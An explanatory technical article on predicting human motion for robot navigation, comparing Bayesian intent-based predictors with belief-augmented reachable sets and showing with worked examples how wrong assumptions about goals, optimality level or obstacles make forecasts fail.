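# How predictions of human behaviour fail when the assumed intent is wrong: optimality level, unmodelled goals and unmodelled obstacles

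## How a robot predicts a person's movements from a model of their intent

In robotics, human motion prediction means forecasting where nearby people will be over the next few seconds. A delivery robot in a shop or a self-driving car at a crossing needs these forecasts because a path that avoids only where a person is now may run through where they are about to be. Some predictors apply fixed rules of motion, others learn from large collections of recorded trajectories, and a third group predicts from a person's intent. People walk towards goals such as doors, chairs and shelves, so a predictor that can work out which door someone wants can also forecast much about their next few steps. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes this third group as assuming that people are rational agents who make optimal decisions about how to move.

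A robot can predict a person's movements with an intent model, a rule that gives the probability of each action the person might take, given what they are trying to do. Real people follow such a rule only loosely, and no robot has a full list of their possible goals. When the rule or the list does not match the person, the prediction can be confident but wrong, and a robot that plans around it may steer into someone. Much of the founding work on this problem dates from 2018 to 2022, but the design it examined is still in use. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of intent model and a fixed list of goals to steer a robot among several people. Their running example is a grocery shopper whose possible goals are the locations of the items.

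### Everything the person could reach

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) considers a small robot that must cross a room while someone walks through it. The person is modelled as a point on the floor that moves at a steady speed and picks a heading at each moment. The robot plans a path that avoids a predicted set of the person's positions, starts along it, and replans as new measurements arrive. The robot's safety and speed both depend on which positions are included in that set.

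The most cautious prediction is the full reachable set, which contains every position the person could reach within a given time, whatever their intent. For a walker who can turn at will, the set is a disc whose radius is walking speed multiplied by time.

Discs of this kind fill a room quickly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people walked at about 1 metre per second and a small drone had to stay inside a 3.66-metre square. Someone in the middle of that square could reach any wall in 1.8 seconds and any corner in 2.6. A drone that had to avoid the whole disc would therefore have nowhere left to go less than three seconds into its plan.

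Reachable sets are still used, though. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) bases a drone's safety on reachable sets that grow around the person's head, torso and limbs. To keep the drone moving, the method does not require it to avoid the whole set. The drone's next command must only leave it able to reach, at each future step, some position outside the person's set. The safety proof covers motions within assumed limits on the person's speed and acceleration. What counts as physically possible is therefore also a modelling assumption, though a far weaker one than a claim about what the person wants.

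### Goals, actions and a belief

At the other extreme stands the Bayesian predictor, which shrinks the forecast by assuming a purpose. The designer writes down a short list of goals, and the intent model supplies the probability of each heading for each goal. The predictor then keeps a belief: one probability per goal, summing to one. After every observed step, Bayes' rule revises it:

b′(g) = p(u | x, g) · b(g) / Σ p(u | x, g′) · b(g′)

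Here x is the person's position, u is the action just observed (such as a heading), g is a goal on the list, b(g) is the old probability of that goal and b′(g) is the new one. The sum in the denominator runs over every goal g′ on the list and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For each goal, the predictor uses the action probabilities to calculate how likely the person is to be at each position after the next step. It repeats this for each step of the forecast, then averages the results across goals, weighted by the belief. This gives a probability for every position at every future step. Nearly all of these probabilities are above zero, so the designer picks a threshold ε, and the predicted set includes only the positions whose probability exceeds it. When ε is zero, the predicted set is the full reachable set, because the usual intent models give every action a nonzero probability.

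Fisac and colleagues set a threshold of 1 percent on the chance of a collision. They describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between safety and liveness, meaning the robot's ability to get anything done, and leave it to the system's designers or operators.

Two intent models recur in this literature. The simpler one, in the two-goal example of Bansal and colleagues, is a Gaussian (a bell curve) over headings:

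u ~ N(μ, σ²), with μ = arctan((g_y − h_y) / (g_x − h_x))

The person stands at (h_x, h_y), the goal is at (g_x, g_y), and μ is the direction from the person to the goal. The spread σ sets how far headings scatter around that direction. Bansal and colleagues fix σ at π/4, or 45 degrees, so about two steps in three fall within 45 degrees of the goal direction and about 95 in 100 fall within 90 degrees.

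The Boltzmann model starts from the value of an action instead of its angle:

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β · Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′; g))

Q measures how good action u is for a person at x who wants to reach g, and the sum runs over every action u′ available to the person. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person is expected to prefer better actions. All actions are equally likely at β = 0, and the probability that the person takes the best one approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

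For walking, Fisac and colleagues use Q = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖: minus the length of the step, minus the distance that remains after it. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and steps are 1 metre long. A step straight at the goal scores −5, a step sideways about −6.1 and a step directly away −7. The two fixed values of β that Fisac and colleagues used as baselines then give very different people. With β = 0.05, the straight step is only about 6 percent more likely than the sideways one. With β = 10, it is some 59,000 times more likely. (Standing still also scores −5, since the formula charges for distance and not for time.)

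σ and β do much the same job from opposite ends. When the goal is far away and the deviations are small, the Boltzmann model is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/(β × step length), so a 45-degree spread corresponds to a β of roughly 1.6 for metre-long steps. The number has no meaning apart from the units of Q. Lu and colleagues score actions by squared distances and let β take the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which cannot be read against the 0.05 and 10 above.

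*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann formula used in robotics to Luce's choice axiom, a principle from mathematical psychology. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead derives the formula from the assumption that a person settles for a result that is good enough. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing else about how the person chooses (the maximum-entropy distribution), and its β is higher when the person tolerates a smaller shortfall.

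Neither derivation shows that people walk this way, and there is evidence that the model has at least one systematic flaw. Luce's axiom concerns distinct options, whereas paths across a room can be almost identical. Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with one good path round the left of an obstacle and one round the right, and 47.5 percent chose the left. Other participants saw two more paths on the right, near-copies of the first. The Boltzmann model counts each copy as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23 percent would choose the left path, but 41 percent did. The group was small (37 people), but the gap was statistically significant. A predictor can therefore have the right goal and obstacle and still assign inaccurate probabilities to the paths.

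### One belief update, worked through

Suppose the person faces north, with goal 1 to the north-west and goal 2 to the north-east, each 45 degrees off the line of sight. The spread is 45 degrees, and the robot initially assigns each goal a probability of 0.50. The person then takes one step straight towards goal 1.

Under goal 1, that heading is at the peak of the bell curve, where the density is 0.51 per radian. Under goal 2, it is 90 degrees off, or two spreads, which multiplies the peak density by exp(−2), about 0.135, to give 0.07. The prior is the same for both goals and cancels, so the new probability of goal 1 is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. If the goals are far enough away that the angles barely change, a second such step raises it to 0.98 and a third to above 0.99, leaving goal 2 with almost no effect on the forecast.

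A step due north is 45 degrees off both goals, so it leaves the belief at 0.50. With the belief undecided, the forecast still covers the middle of the room one step ahead, but mostly misses it ten steps ahead. The model treats the scatter of each step as independent, so the errors average out along a path, and the overall direction of a ten-step walk to goal 1 has a spread of about 45/√10, or 14 degrees. North is then more than three spreads from either goal, and the density there is under 1 percent of its peak. The forecast splits into two lobes with a gap between them. Bansal and colleagues describe the same effect, noting that a run of moderately likely actions can lead to positions that are very unlikely overall. When their walker headed for a point midway between the two listed goals, the Bayesian predictor gave the true path too little probability, and the robot and the person collided.

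### Three ways to be wrong about intent

That walker had an unmodelled goal, a destination or other aim that is not on the predictor's list. The aim does not have to be a place. Fisac and colleagues mention someone searching for a misplaced object and someone pacing during a phone call, and no single destination describes either person's aim.

A predictor can also have the person's goal right but their optimality level wrong. The optimality level is how closely a person's actions follow the best action for their goal, from exact to random. If σ is fixed at 45 degrees, the predicted scatter is too large for someone who walks straight to the door and too small for someone who drifts there while reading a message.

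An unmodelled obstacle is something the person avoids but the predictor's model leaves out. In the version Fisac and colleagues tested, the person wants to reach one of the goals in the model but curves around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's map.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. The missing goal and the missing spill both fit that description because the model includes neither. A wrong optimality level is a milder case because a value of σ other than the fixed one the model uses might describe the person well enough.

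The causes differ, but the predictor's only evidence about them is the angle between the observed heading and the direction of each listed goal. A step 60 degrees off the line to the door gets 41 percent of the peak density, whether the walker is daydreaming, avoiding a puddle or taking the most efficient route to a door that isn't listed. In the Boltzmann model, all three are likewise choices of an action with a low Q, which can be represented only by a low β, meaning an irrational person. Fisac and colleagues therefore write of people who "appear" irrational, and treat β as a measure of how well the model is performing rather than a trait of the walker.

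An observer could often tell a distracted walker from one avoiding a spill, because the distracted walker strays to both sides of the line to the goal, while the other strays to one side and then comes back. The two standard models do not capture this difference. Both treat the direction of each step as an independent random draw around the goal direction, so ten deviations to the left are as likely as five to the left and five to the right, if the angles are the same size.

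### Why the belief cannot show that every goal is wrong

The robot cannot tell from its belief that the person wants none of the goals on its list. The update divides the goals' probabilities by their sum, so they cannot all fall together. If some step is a thousand times less likely than usual under every goal, the factor of a thousand cancels and the belief does not change.

Suppose the person in the worked example turns round and walks south-west. This heading is at right angles to the direction of goal 1 and opposite to that of goal 2, so it is poor evidence for either. But the update depends only on how well it fits each goal relative to the other, and the heading is two spreads from the direction of goal 1 and four from that of goal 2. The probability of goal 1 therefore rises from 0.50 to above 0.99, whereas walking straight towards goal 1 raised it only to 0.88.

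The sign of trouble is in the denominator, which the predictor uses for scaling and then discards. For the south-west step it comes to about 0.034 per radian. A person choosing headings completely at random would produce that step with a density of 0.159, so pure chance explains it more than four times as well as the list of goals does. Random walking is not on the list, however, and the comparison never takes place. (Inferring β online is one way of putting it there.)

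More observation does not generally help. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that when the truth lies outside the model, the belief still concentrates near the entries closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The robot has a finite list of entries, and for that case *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that if a single entry is closest, its probability tends to 1, whether or not the truth is on the list. Jewson points out that the effect of a misspecified model generally persists as data accumulate, unlike that of a bad starting belief.

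The finite-list theorem assumes independent observations from one unchanging source. A person crossing a room doesn't quite fit this assumption, because the angles to the goals change with every step. The theorem therefore describes the general tendency, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular walk will take to mislead the robot.

When two entries are equally wrong, the theorem does not determine which one the belief will favour, but the belief often moves far from even odds anyway. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a small example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A fair coin produces the data, but the model allows only a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time or one that does so 80 percent of the time, which are equally far from the truth. After 100 tosses, there is at least a 32 percent chance that the odds favour one of them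 by more than 32 to 1, because the numbers of heads and tails are rarely equal.

Much the same happens with the walker heading between two goals. If the goals are distant and the walker's heading wobbles around north by 15 degrees, independently at each step, then each wobble to the left is evidence for goal 1 and each wobble to the right is evidence for goal 2. This evidence adds up like a random walk. After 25 steps, the robot's belief in one of the goals will have risen above 0.96 for about one such walker in three, and chance alone determines which goal that is.

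### Measuring accuracy and conservatism

Predictors are compared on both accuracy and conservatism, because a predicted set can miss the person or be too large. Accuracy is the percentage of time steps at which the predicted set contains the person's entire true future path. If a forecast covers the next three seconds and the person leaves the set even briefly during that time, the time step counts as a miss. Conservatism is the volume of the predicted set as a percentage of the full reachable set. A good predictor has high accuracy and low conservatism.

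The full reachable set scores 100 percent on both conservatism and accuracy. Its conservatism is 100 percent because the set is itself the baseline for that measure. Its accuracy is 100 percent because it contains everywhere the person can physically go, provided the assumed top speed is right. These scores don't measure how well the method models human behaviour. A useful predictor has to cover a smaller volume that still contains the person's actual path.

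Both numbers measure the forecast, not the robot's behaviour. A forecast error may do no harm when the person is on the far side of the room, but an error of a few centimetres in a doorway may cause a collision. Fisac and colleagues measured the consequences more directly by recording the drone's smallest distance from the person and the time it took to arrive.

The threshold ε lets a designer trade volume for accuracy. Lowering it enlarges the Bayesian predictor's set and can only raise accuracy. But the set grows by adding the excluded positions that are most probable under the intent model first, and if the model is wrong, that order is wrong too. For the walker between two goals, the set first expands around the two lobes, where nobody is going, and reaches the middle of the gap late. The volume therefore grows long before the set includes the true path. The belief-augmented reachable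 set, which uses the intent model only to discard very unlikely actions, aims to gain more accuracy for the volume it adds.

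## Using the intent model only to rule out unlikely actions

The belief-augmented reachable set contains the positions a person could reach by taking only actions to which the intent model gives a probability above a threshold, with the belief about the person's intent updated along each predicted path. Bansal and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) developed it for robots whose intent model may be wrong. All actions above the threshold count equally, even if one is twenty times more likely than another.

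The robot keeps some of the caution of planning for the full reachable set without having to guard against every possible action. If the intent model misjudges how likely an action is, the forecast leaves that action out only when the mistaken estimate falls below the threshold.

### How the predictor builds the set

Suppose again that a person faces north, with goal 1 to the north-west and goal 2 to the north-east, each 45 degrees off, and that the intent model has a spread of 45 degrees. The predictor starts from the person's position and the robot's current belief and works forward:

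1. For each heading, it takes the density under each goal and averages these densities, weighted by the belief: p(u | x, b) = Σ b(g) · p(u | x, g).
2. It drops every heading whose averaged density is below the likelihood threshold δ.
3. It treats all the remaining headings as equally possible and moves the person a step along each.
4. For each of these steps, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, as if the robot had just seen the person take that step.
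5. It repeats the process from each new position and belief until the forecast ends, then discards the beliefs and keeps the positions.

Bajcsy and colleagues set δ to 0.02 per radian, about 4 percent of the density of a step straight toward a goal to which the robot assigns probability one. When the robot assigns each goal a probability of one half, the predictor keeps every heading within about 147 degrees of north and rules out only a 67-degree wedge behind the person. When the robot assigns probability one to goal 1, the predictor keeps the headings within about 114 degrees of that goal, and the excluded wedge widens to 131 degrees.

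### Why the belief has to change along each path

Someone who has just walked towards goal 1 is probably still going there. Using the robot's current belief at every step of the forecast would be simpler, but the forecast would then describe a person who picks a new goal at random from that same belief after each step.

A step due east shows the effect of updating the belief along each predicted path. The step is 45 degrees off goal 2 and 135 degrees off goal 1, and at a belief of one half its density is 0.157. After one step straight towards goal 1, the belief in goal 2 falls to 0.12 and the density of an eastward step falls to 0.042. After a second such step the density is 0.011, and the predictor no longer extends that path to the east. If the predictor reused the initial belief at every step, the density would stay at 0.157, and the forecast would include people who walk towards goal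 1 for several seconds and then turn east at any moment.

Updating the belief can also widen the forecast. Suppose the robot gives goal 1 a probability of 0.98. An eastward step falls below the threshold at first, but a step straight at goal 2 has a density of 0.077, so the predictor keeps it. On that path the belief in goal 2 rises from 0.02 to 0.12, which brings eastward steps back above the threshold. The forecast therefore spreads towards goal 2 even when the robot is nearly sure of goal 1, and it can include the path of a person who is actually heading for goal 2.

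### The joint dynamics and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

To keep a separate belief for each path, the predictor treats the belief as part of the person's state. With two goals, the joint state z has three coordinates: two for the position and one for the belief in goal 1. (The belief in goal 2 is whatever remains.) The person's heading u changes all three:

dx/dt = (v cos u, v sin u)

db(g)/dt = γ · (b′(g) − b(g)) + k(b(g))

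Here v is the walking speed, b′(g) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after an observation of u, and γ is the number of observations per second. The term k accounts for changes of goal and is zero if the goal is fixed. If the person keeps their goal with probability α at each step and otherwise draws one from a fixed distribution Δ, then k = (1 − α)(Δ(g) − b(g)), which pulls the belief towards Δ.

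This continuous version spreads each update over time, so the belief changes more slowly than in a step-by-step calculation. If a person walks straight at goal 1 for one observation interval, the belief rises from 0.50 to about 0.78, whereas a single Bayesian update would raise it to 0.88.

The person can change heading at any moment, so the predictor can't list the possible paths one by one. It solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation instead, which describes how the boundary of the whole set moves:

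∂V/∂τ + max ∇V · f(z, u) = 0, with V(0, z) = l(z)

The function V(τ, z) is zero or negative if some permitted sequence of headings brings the person to the joint state z at time τ, and positive otherwise. As Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, such a function is used to turn the yes-or-no question of whether the system can reach a state into a number whose sign gives the answer. The starting function l is negative in a small ball around the person's current position and belief, and positive outside it. The term f(z, u) collects the rates of change given above.

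At the boundary of the set, the gradient ∇V points straight outwards. The product ∇V · f therefore measures how fast a heading would carry the person out across the boundary, and the maximum selects the permitted heading that would do so fastest. Solving the equation moves each part of the boundary at the outward speed produced by that heading.

The equation is easy to check when there is no belief and the person may take any heading. The solution is then V = (distance from the start) − (starting radius) − vτ, which is zero on a circle that grows at walking speed and bounds the full reachable set. In the belief-augmented version, the maximum is taken over fewer headings, and the belief at that point determines which ones.

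Finally, the predictor projects the set onto positions, so it includes a position if the person can arrive there with any belief at all. This loses some useful information. By the time a person is near goal 1, they will usually have shown the robot which way they were going, but the planner receives only the combined set and has to avoid both sides of the room. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related objection to forward reachable sets in general, which it considers overly conservative because they leave out the robot's ability to evade the person once it sees what they do.

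### A walker who heads between two goals

Now suppose the person walks north, towards a third goal that is not on the list. As in the earlier example, these steps leave the belief at one half. Each step has a density of 0.31 under either listed goal, so its average density is also 0.31, about fifteen times the threshold. The predictor therefore keeps every step, and the whole walk lies inside the set.

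North is the most likely heading when the belief is split evenly between the two goals. A step straight toward either goal has an averaged density of only 0.29, because it fits the other goal poorly.

The Bayesian predictor gives the first northward step the same density, but its later forecasts miss the walker because it multiplies densities along the path. In the forecasts of Bajcsy and colleagues, two seconds of walking took 18 steps. Under either goal, each northward step is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, times as likely as a step straight towards that goal, so 18 northward steps are e^(−9), or about 1/8,100, times as likely as 18 steps straight towards it. This ratio isn't the exact probability of finding the person where the northward steps lead, because a forecast adds up all the paths to a position. But hardly any other path gets that far north in two seconds, so the forecast still gives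 that position very little weight.

The size of this discount depends heavily on how the designer divides up time. For the same two-second walk, the ratio would be one in 90 with 9 steps and about one in 66 million with 36. The model treats deviations at different steps as independent, so finer steps give them more chances to average out. The belief-augmented predictor tests each step separately, so its threshold doesn't compound across steps.

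Bansal and colleagues tried the midway walk with a real person and a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, while motion-capture cameras tracked the person 200 times a second. The robot steered around the person safely when it avoided the belief-augmented set, but had to leave the test area when it avoided the full reachable set. The demonstration covered a single scenario, which they chose because the Bayesian predictor fails in it.

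This protection ends soon after the walker passes the listed goals. If those goals are 5 metres away at the start, the walker draws level with them after 3.5 metres. Both goals are then at right angles to the walker's path, and a northward step still has a density of 0.07. After another 1.6 metres, both goals are more than 114 degrees from the walker's heading, the density falls below 0.02, and the predictor rules out any further step north. In this example, an unmodelled goal between the two listed ones is harmless, but one far beyond them leads the predictor to rule out steps the walker will take.

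### When the set is sure to contain the true path

Bansal and colleagues give a condition under which the set covers what the person does. Let g* be the person's true goal, whether or not it is on the list. For every heading u:

if p(u | x, g*) ≥ δ, then p(u | x, b) ≥ δ

Any action that is reasonably likely for this person must also be reasonably likely under the robot's current belief. The set then contains every position the person can reach through actions with a density of at least δ under the true goal. The robot's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they keep the person's likely actions at or above the threshold.

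Bansal and colleagues state the condition for the initial belief, but it also has to hold as the belief changes along the path. Suppose the true goal is due north, the person scatters around it with the same 45-degree spread, and the belief is split evenly between the goals. The condition holds at the start, because the person's likely headings extend 114 degrees either side of north and the predictor keeps headings up to 147 degrees either side. Then the person steps due west, perhaps to let someone pass, and the belief in goal 1 jumps to 0.98. If the next step is due east, its density is 0.069 under the true goal but only 0.011 under the updated belief. The predictor drops the path, even though both steps were well above the threshold under the true goal.

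The condition can also fail for goals that are on the list. If goal 1 is the true goal and the belief is split evenly, headings between about 102 and 114 degrees from goal 1, on the side away from goal 2, pass the threshold under goal 1 but fail it in the average. Some range of headings like this exists at any belief short of certainty, unless the two goals lie in the same direction. So at the start, the condition holds for the unlisted goal in the middle but fails for both listed goals.

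A weaker guarantee is more practical for listed goals. The averaged density is never less than b(g*) · p(u | x, g*), so the predictor always keeps actions whose density under the true goal is at least δ / b(g*). This threshold is 0.04 when the belief in the true goal is 0.5, and 0.2 when the belief is 0.1. The higher threshold still includes headings within 61 degrees of the goal. The predictor therefore keeps the actions of a person walking fairly directly to a listed goal until the robot has nearly ruled that goal out.

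The method fails most clearly when people turn back. If the robot is certain that the person is heading for goal 1, but the person remembers their keys and walks directly away from it, the density of that heading is 0.0002, a hundredth of the threshold. The set still extends slightly behind the person, because the predictor allows headings of 114 degrees to the left and to the right, and someone who alternated between them would drift backwards at 41 percent of walking speed. At the 0.6 metres per second that Bajcsy and colleagues assume, the set extends 25 centimetres behind the starting point after one second, while the person who turned round is 60 centimetres behind it and therefore outside the set.

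New observations don't always correct the forecast. If a person walks due south, 135 degrees away from the directions of both goals, the belief about which goal they are heading for doesn't change. The density of a southward step is 0.006 whatever the belief, so each new forecast leaves out the direction in which the person is already walking.

Hu and colleagues measured what can happen when people break an assumption of this kind. Their method applies a threshold to hypotheses about the person rather than to single actions. In their simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, each with a different range of velocities. While the probability the car assigns to one type is below the threshold, the car ignores velocities that only that type could produce. Safety is guaranteed only if people never act as a type that the car is currently ignoring.

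In the simplest version, with a threshold of 0.2, the car had no failures in 1,000 simulated trials when people kept to this rule. When they could act as a type with a belief as low as 0.05, it failed in 3.3 percent of trials. A car that guarded against both types at all times never failed, but it finished in about 6.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.8. In a larger version, the simulated person was an adversary trained to cause failures, and the failure rate rose from 5.7 percent to 36.4 percent once the adversary could break the rule. The car's policy in that version was a learned approximation, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply even when the rule held. An adversary is a much harsher test than a forgetful pedestrian, but the comparison shows how much safety can depend on which actions the designer rules out of the forecast.

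### Raising the threshold

δ determines how much the forecast relies on the intent model. At δ = 0 the predictor keeps every heading, so the forecast is the full reachable set. The table shows which headings the predictor keeps at higher values of δ in the two-goal example.

| δ (per radian) | Full belief in goal 1: degrees kept either side of goal 1 | Even belief: degrees kept either side of north |
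|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 114 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 107 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 35 |

Raising the threshold δ brings the set closer to the Bayesian forecast because it removes moderately likely steps. At low values of δ, the predictor keeps long sequences of these steps that are very unlikely as a whole, such as the backward zigzag. These sequences are the main reason the set is larger than the Bayesian predictor's. In the simulations of Bajcsy and colleagues, it was about twice as large at δ = 0.02.

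A higher threshold also makes the forecast depend more on the starting belief. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with an initial belief of 0.8 in goal 1. With the angles used here, a step straight at goal 2 then has a density of 0.157. A threshold of 0.1 keeps that step, and the predicted set spreads towards both goals, but a threshold of 0.2 drops it. The remaining steps are mostly evidence for goal 1, so the belief in goal 1 tends to rise along the predicted paths, which rules out more of the headings towards goal 2. The forecast therefore reinforces the initial belief even if it was wrong.

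When the threshold is as high as δ = 0.3 and belief is split evenly between the two goals, the predictor keeps the heading between them but drops a first step straight towards either goal, because the averaged density of that step is 0.29. Just above δ = 0.31, it drops every heading and the set is empty.

How cautious a given δ is depends on the spread σ in the intent model, because δ is a density. With σ at 45 degrees and the goal certain, a threshold of 0.02 keeps headings up to 114 degrees from the goal direction. If the designer assumes that people walk very exactly and sets σ to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the same threshold keeps only headings within 19 degrees of it. A person who strays further than that will leave the set, even though the robot has the right goal and a low threshold. The method therefore tolerates a wrong optimality level better when the designer has assumed too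 much scatter than too little.

### What the computation costs

The usual way to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is to store V at every point of a grid over the joint state. Doubling the length of the forecast roughly doubles the work. Adding a goal increases the work far more, because each goal beyond the first adds a belief coordinate to the grid. With 50 grid points per coordinate, the grid has 125,000 points for two goals, 6.25 million for three and more than 15 billion for five.

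Bajcsy and colleagues compare this with a Bayesian predictor for people who may change goals during the forecast. Their version considers every sequence of goals the person might hold. With two goals, there are 2,048 sequences over 11 steps and 262,144 over 18. They found forecasts longer than 11 steps, or 1.8 seconds, too slow to compute in practice.

But a Bayesian predictor doesn't need to list those sequences, because in the paper's model the person's next move depends only on the current position and goal. The predictor can store one probability for each pair of position and goal and update them all at every step. This is the standard method for hidden Markov models, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. That computation also doesn't grow exponentially with the number of goals, as it does for the belief-augmented set. The better argument for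 the belief-augmented set is how it behaves when the intent model is wrong.

Faster hardware has made low-dimensional cases much easier. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, computed three-dimensional reachable sets 112 times a second and four-dimensional ones 61 times a second on a single workstation graphics card. In the joint state used here, three dimensions correspond to two goals and four to three. Their benchmarks are pursuit and navigation problems in which the solver works backwards from an unsafe state, so the speeds may not carry over exactly to human prediction. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit of grid methods at fewer than six dimensions, which would allow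 at most four goals.

Neural networks can replace the grid when there are more dimensions. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds uncertain quantities, such as a vehicle's turning ability, to the state, much as the belief-augmented predictor adds the belief. The network trained offline for 75 minutes on a problem with three state variables and one such quantity, and a robot could then look up the right set as conditions changed. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions, enough in principle for dozens of goals. But a learned solution is only approximate. If it places the boundary too far in, the robot can miss positions that the exact set contains, even when the intent model is right about the person.

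## The controlled test of the three errors

The examples so far show that a predictor can stay accurate despite some errors by using the intent model only to rule out unlikely actions. They don't show how much accuracy it keeps as the error grows, or how much extra space its predictions must cover to keep that accuracy. Bajcsy and colleagues measure both in simulations that change the person's optimality level, goal or obstacles one at a time while the predictors stay the same.

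Both predictors assume two goals, a spread of 45 degrees and a person who never changes goal. Both initially give the two goals equal probability. The belief-augmented predictor uses δ = 0.02 per radian. In Bajcsy and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of forecasts, the Bayesian set contains the most likely positions, up to 98 percent of the total probability.

| Error | What changed between runs | What stayed the same | Simulated walks |
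|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong optimality level | True spread of headings, at five levels from 0 to 180 degrees | The person heads for goal 1 | 35 (seven random starting positions per level) |
| Unmodelled goal | Destination, at seven random points | Starting position, straight path | 7 |
| Unmodelled obstacle | A circle or rectangle blocking the straight line to goal 2 | Starting position, destination | 7 |

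They recorded accuracy and conservatism at every time step and averaged them over the walk. Accuracy requires the person's whole future path to stay inside the set, so even a Bayesian predictor with a perfect intent model can't be expected to score 100 percent. If each of 18 future sets leaves out 2 percent of the probability, the chance that a whole path stays inside is between 64 and 98 percent, depending on how much the misses at different steps overlap.

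### More exact or more random than assumed

In the optimality test, each heading is a random draw around the direction of goal 1. A true spread of zero gives a straight line, and a spread of 180 degrees is close to choosing directions at random. The belief-augmented predictor stayed highly accurate at all five levels. Its predicted sets covered about 45 percent of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian predictor's.

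High accuracy at the random end is weak evidence about the intent model, because random steps mostly cancel out. About 36 percent of a random walker's steps go in directions that the predictor rules out when it is certain of goal 1. But at the 0.6 metres per second that the simulations assume, someone who takes 18 random steps in two seconds typically ends up only about 28 centimetres from where they started, although they could have reached 120. The belief-augmented set includes some ground behind the person, so it will usually contain someone who stays near the starting point.

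Even when a person walks straight to a listed goal, an assumed spread of 45 degrees makes the Bayesian predictor's forecast too slow as well as too wide. That spread implies wandering, which reduces the average speed of approach to a distant goal to only 73 percent of walking speed. After 18 steps, the forecast is centred 88 centimetres ahead, with a spread of about 9 centimetres along the line of travel. The person is actually 120 centimetres ahead, which is 3.5 times that spread beyond the centre and outside a 98 percent set, although the robot assumed the right goal.

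With nine longer steps over the same two seconds, the spread is 13 centimetres and the walker is close to the edge of the set. A designer's choice of time step can therefore determine whether a Bayesian predictor passes or fails with a perfectly efficient person. The belief-augmented predictor doesn't have this problem, because a step straight towards the goal is the most likely one.

The figure of 45 percent also depends on the room. If the robot is certain of a distant goal, the person can reach about 76 percent of the full disc using headings that pass the threshold. If the person is standing at the goal, they can drift away from it at no more than 41 percent of walking speed, because every permitted heading lies within 114 degrees of the direction back to the goal. The set then covers about 17 percent of the disc. The published average lies between these values and would probably be higher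 in a large hall where people spend most of their time far from any goal.

### Goals that are not on the list

To test unmodelled goals, Bajcsy and colleagues drew seven destinations spread widely over the floor and ordered them by increasing distance from the nearest listed goal. The Bayesian predictor's accuracy dropped further as the person's behaviour fitted the listed goals less well. The belief-augmented predictor stayed more accurate than the Bayesian one, but the paper does not claim that it is immune to unmodelled goals.

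The geometry of the worked example suggests why the Bayesian predictor's accuracy falls so fast. Someone who walks in a straight line keeps supplying the same evidence, so the belief soon settles on whichever listed goal lies closest to that line. If the line is 15 degrees off a distant listed goal, the person is 31 centimetres to one side of the forecast's centre line after two seconds. The forecast's sideways spread is about 17 centimetres by then, so this deviation is unusual but not extraordinary. At 30 degrees, the person is 60 centimetres to the side, more than three times the spread.

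The belief-augmented predictor tolerates much larger angles. Once the robot is certain of the nearest listed goal, the forecast includes headings up to 114 degrees from that goal's direction. With distant goals to the north-west and north-east, this leaves out only a wedge of about 41 degrees directly behind the person. Just outside that wedge, the predictor can fail briefly and then recover. A person who walks 150 degrees west of north is outside the first forecast, which treats the goals as equally likely, but after a step or two the belief in goal 1 rises enough for the forecast to include that direction.

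These angles show a weakness in ranking goals by their distance from the list. A destination well beyond goal 1 may be as far from the list as one behind the person's back, but someone walking to the first stays inside the set until they pass goal 1, while someone who turns round is outside it from the start. With a single ranking, a designer can't tell whether distance or direction causes the failures.

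Seven destinations are also very few. Even if the predictor had contained the whole path to all seven, and they were independent random draws, the failure rate across the destinations people might choose could still be as high as 35 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Each destination has only one straight path from one starting point, so the runs don't test how the same trip would go for a person who hesitates or starts somewhere else.

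### Detours round an unseen obstacle

In the obstacle test, the person always wants to reach goal 2, which is on the robot's list, but an obstacle the robot doesn't model blocks the straight path. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated seven detours around circles and rectangles and ordered them by how far the person strayed from the direct route. Again, the Bayesian predictor lost more accuracy as the detour grew, and the belief-augmented predictor lost less.

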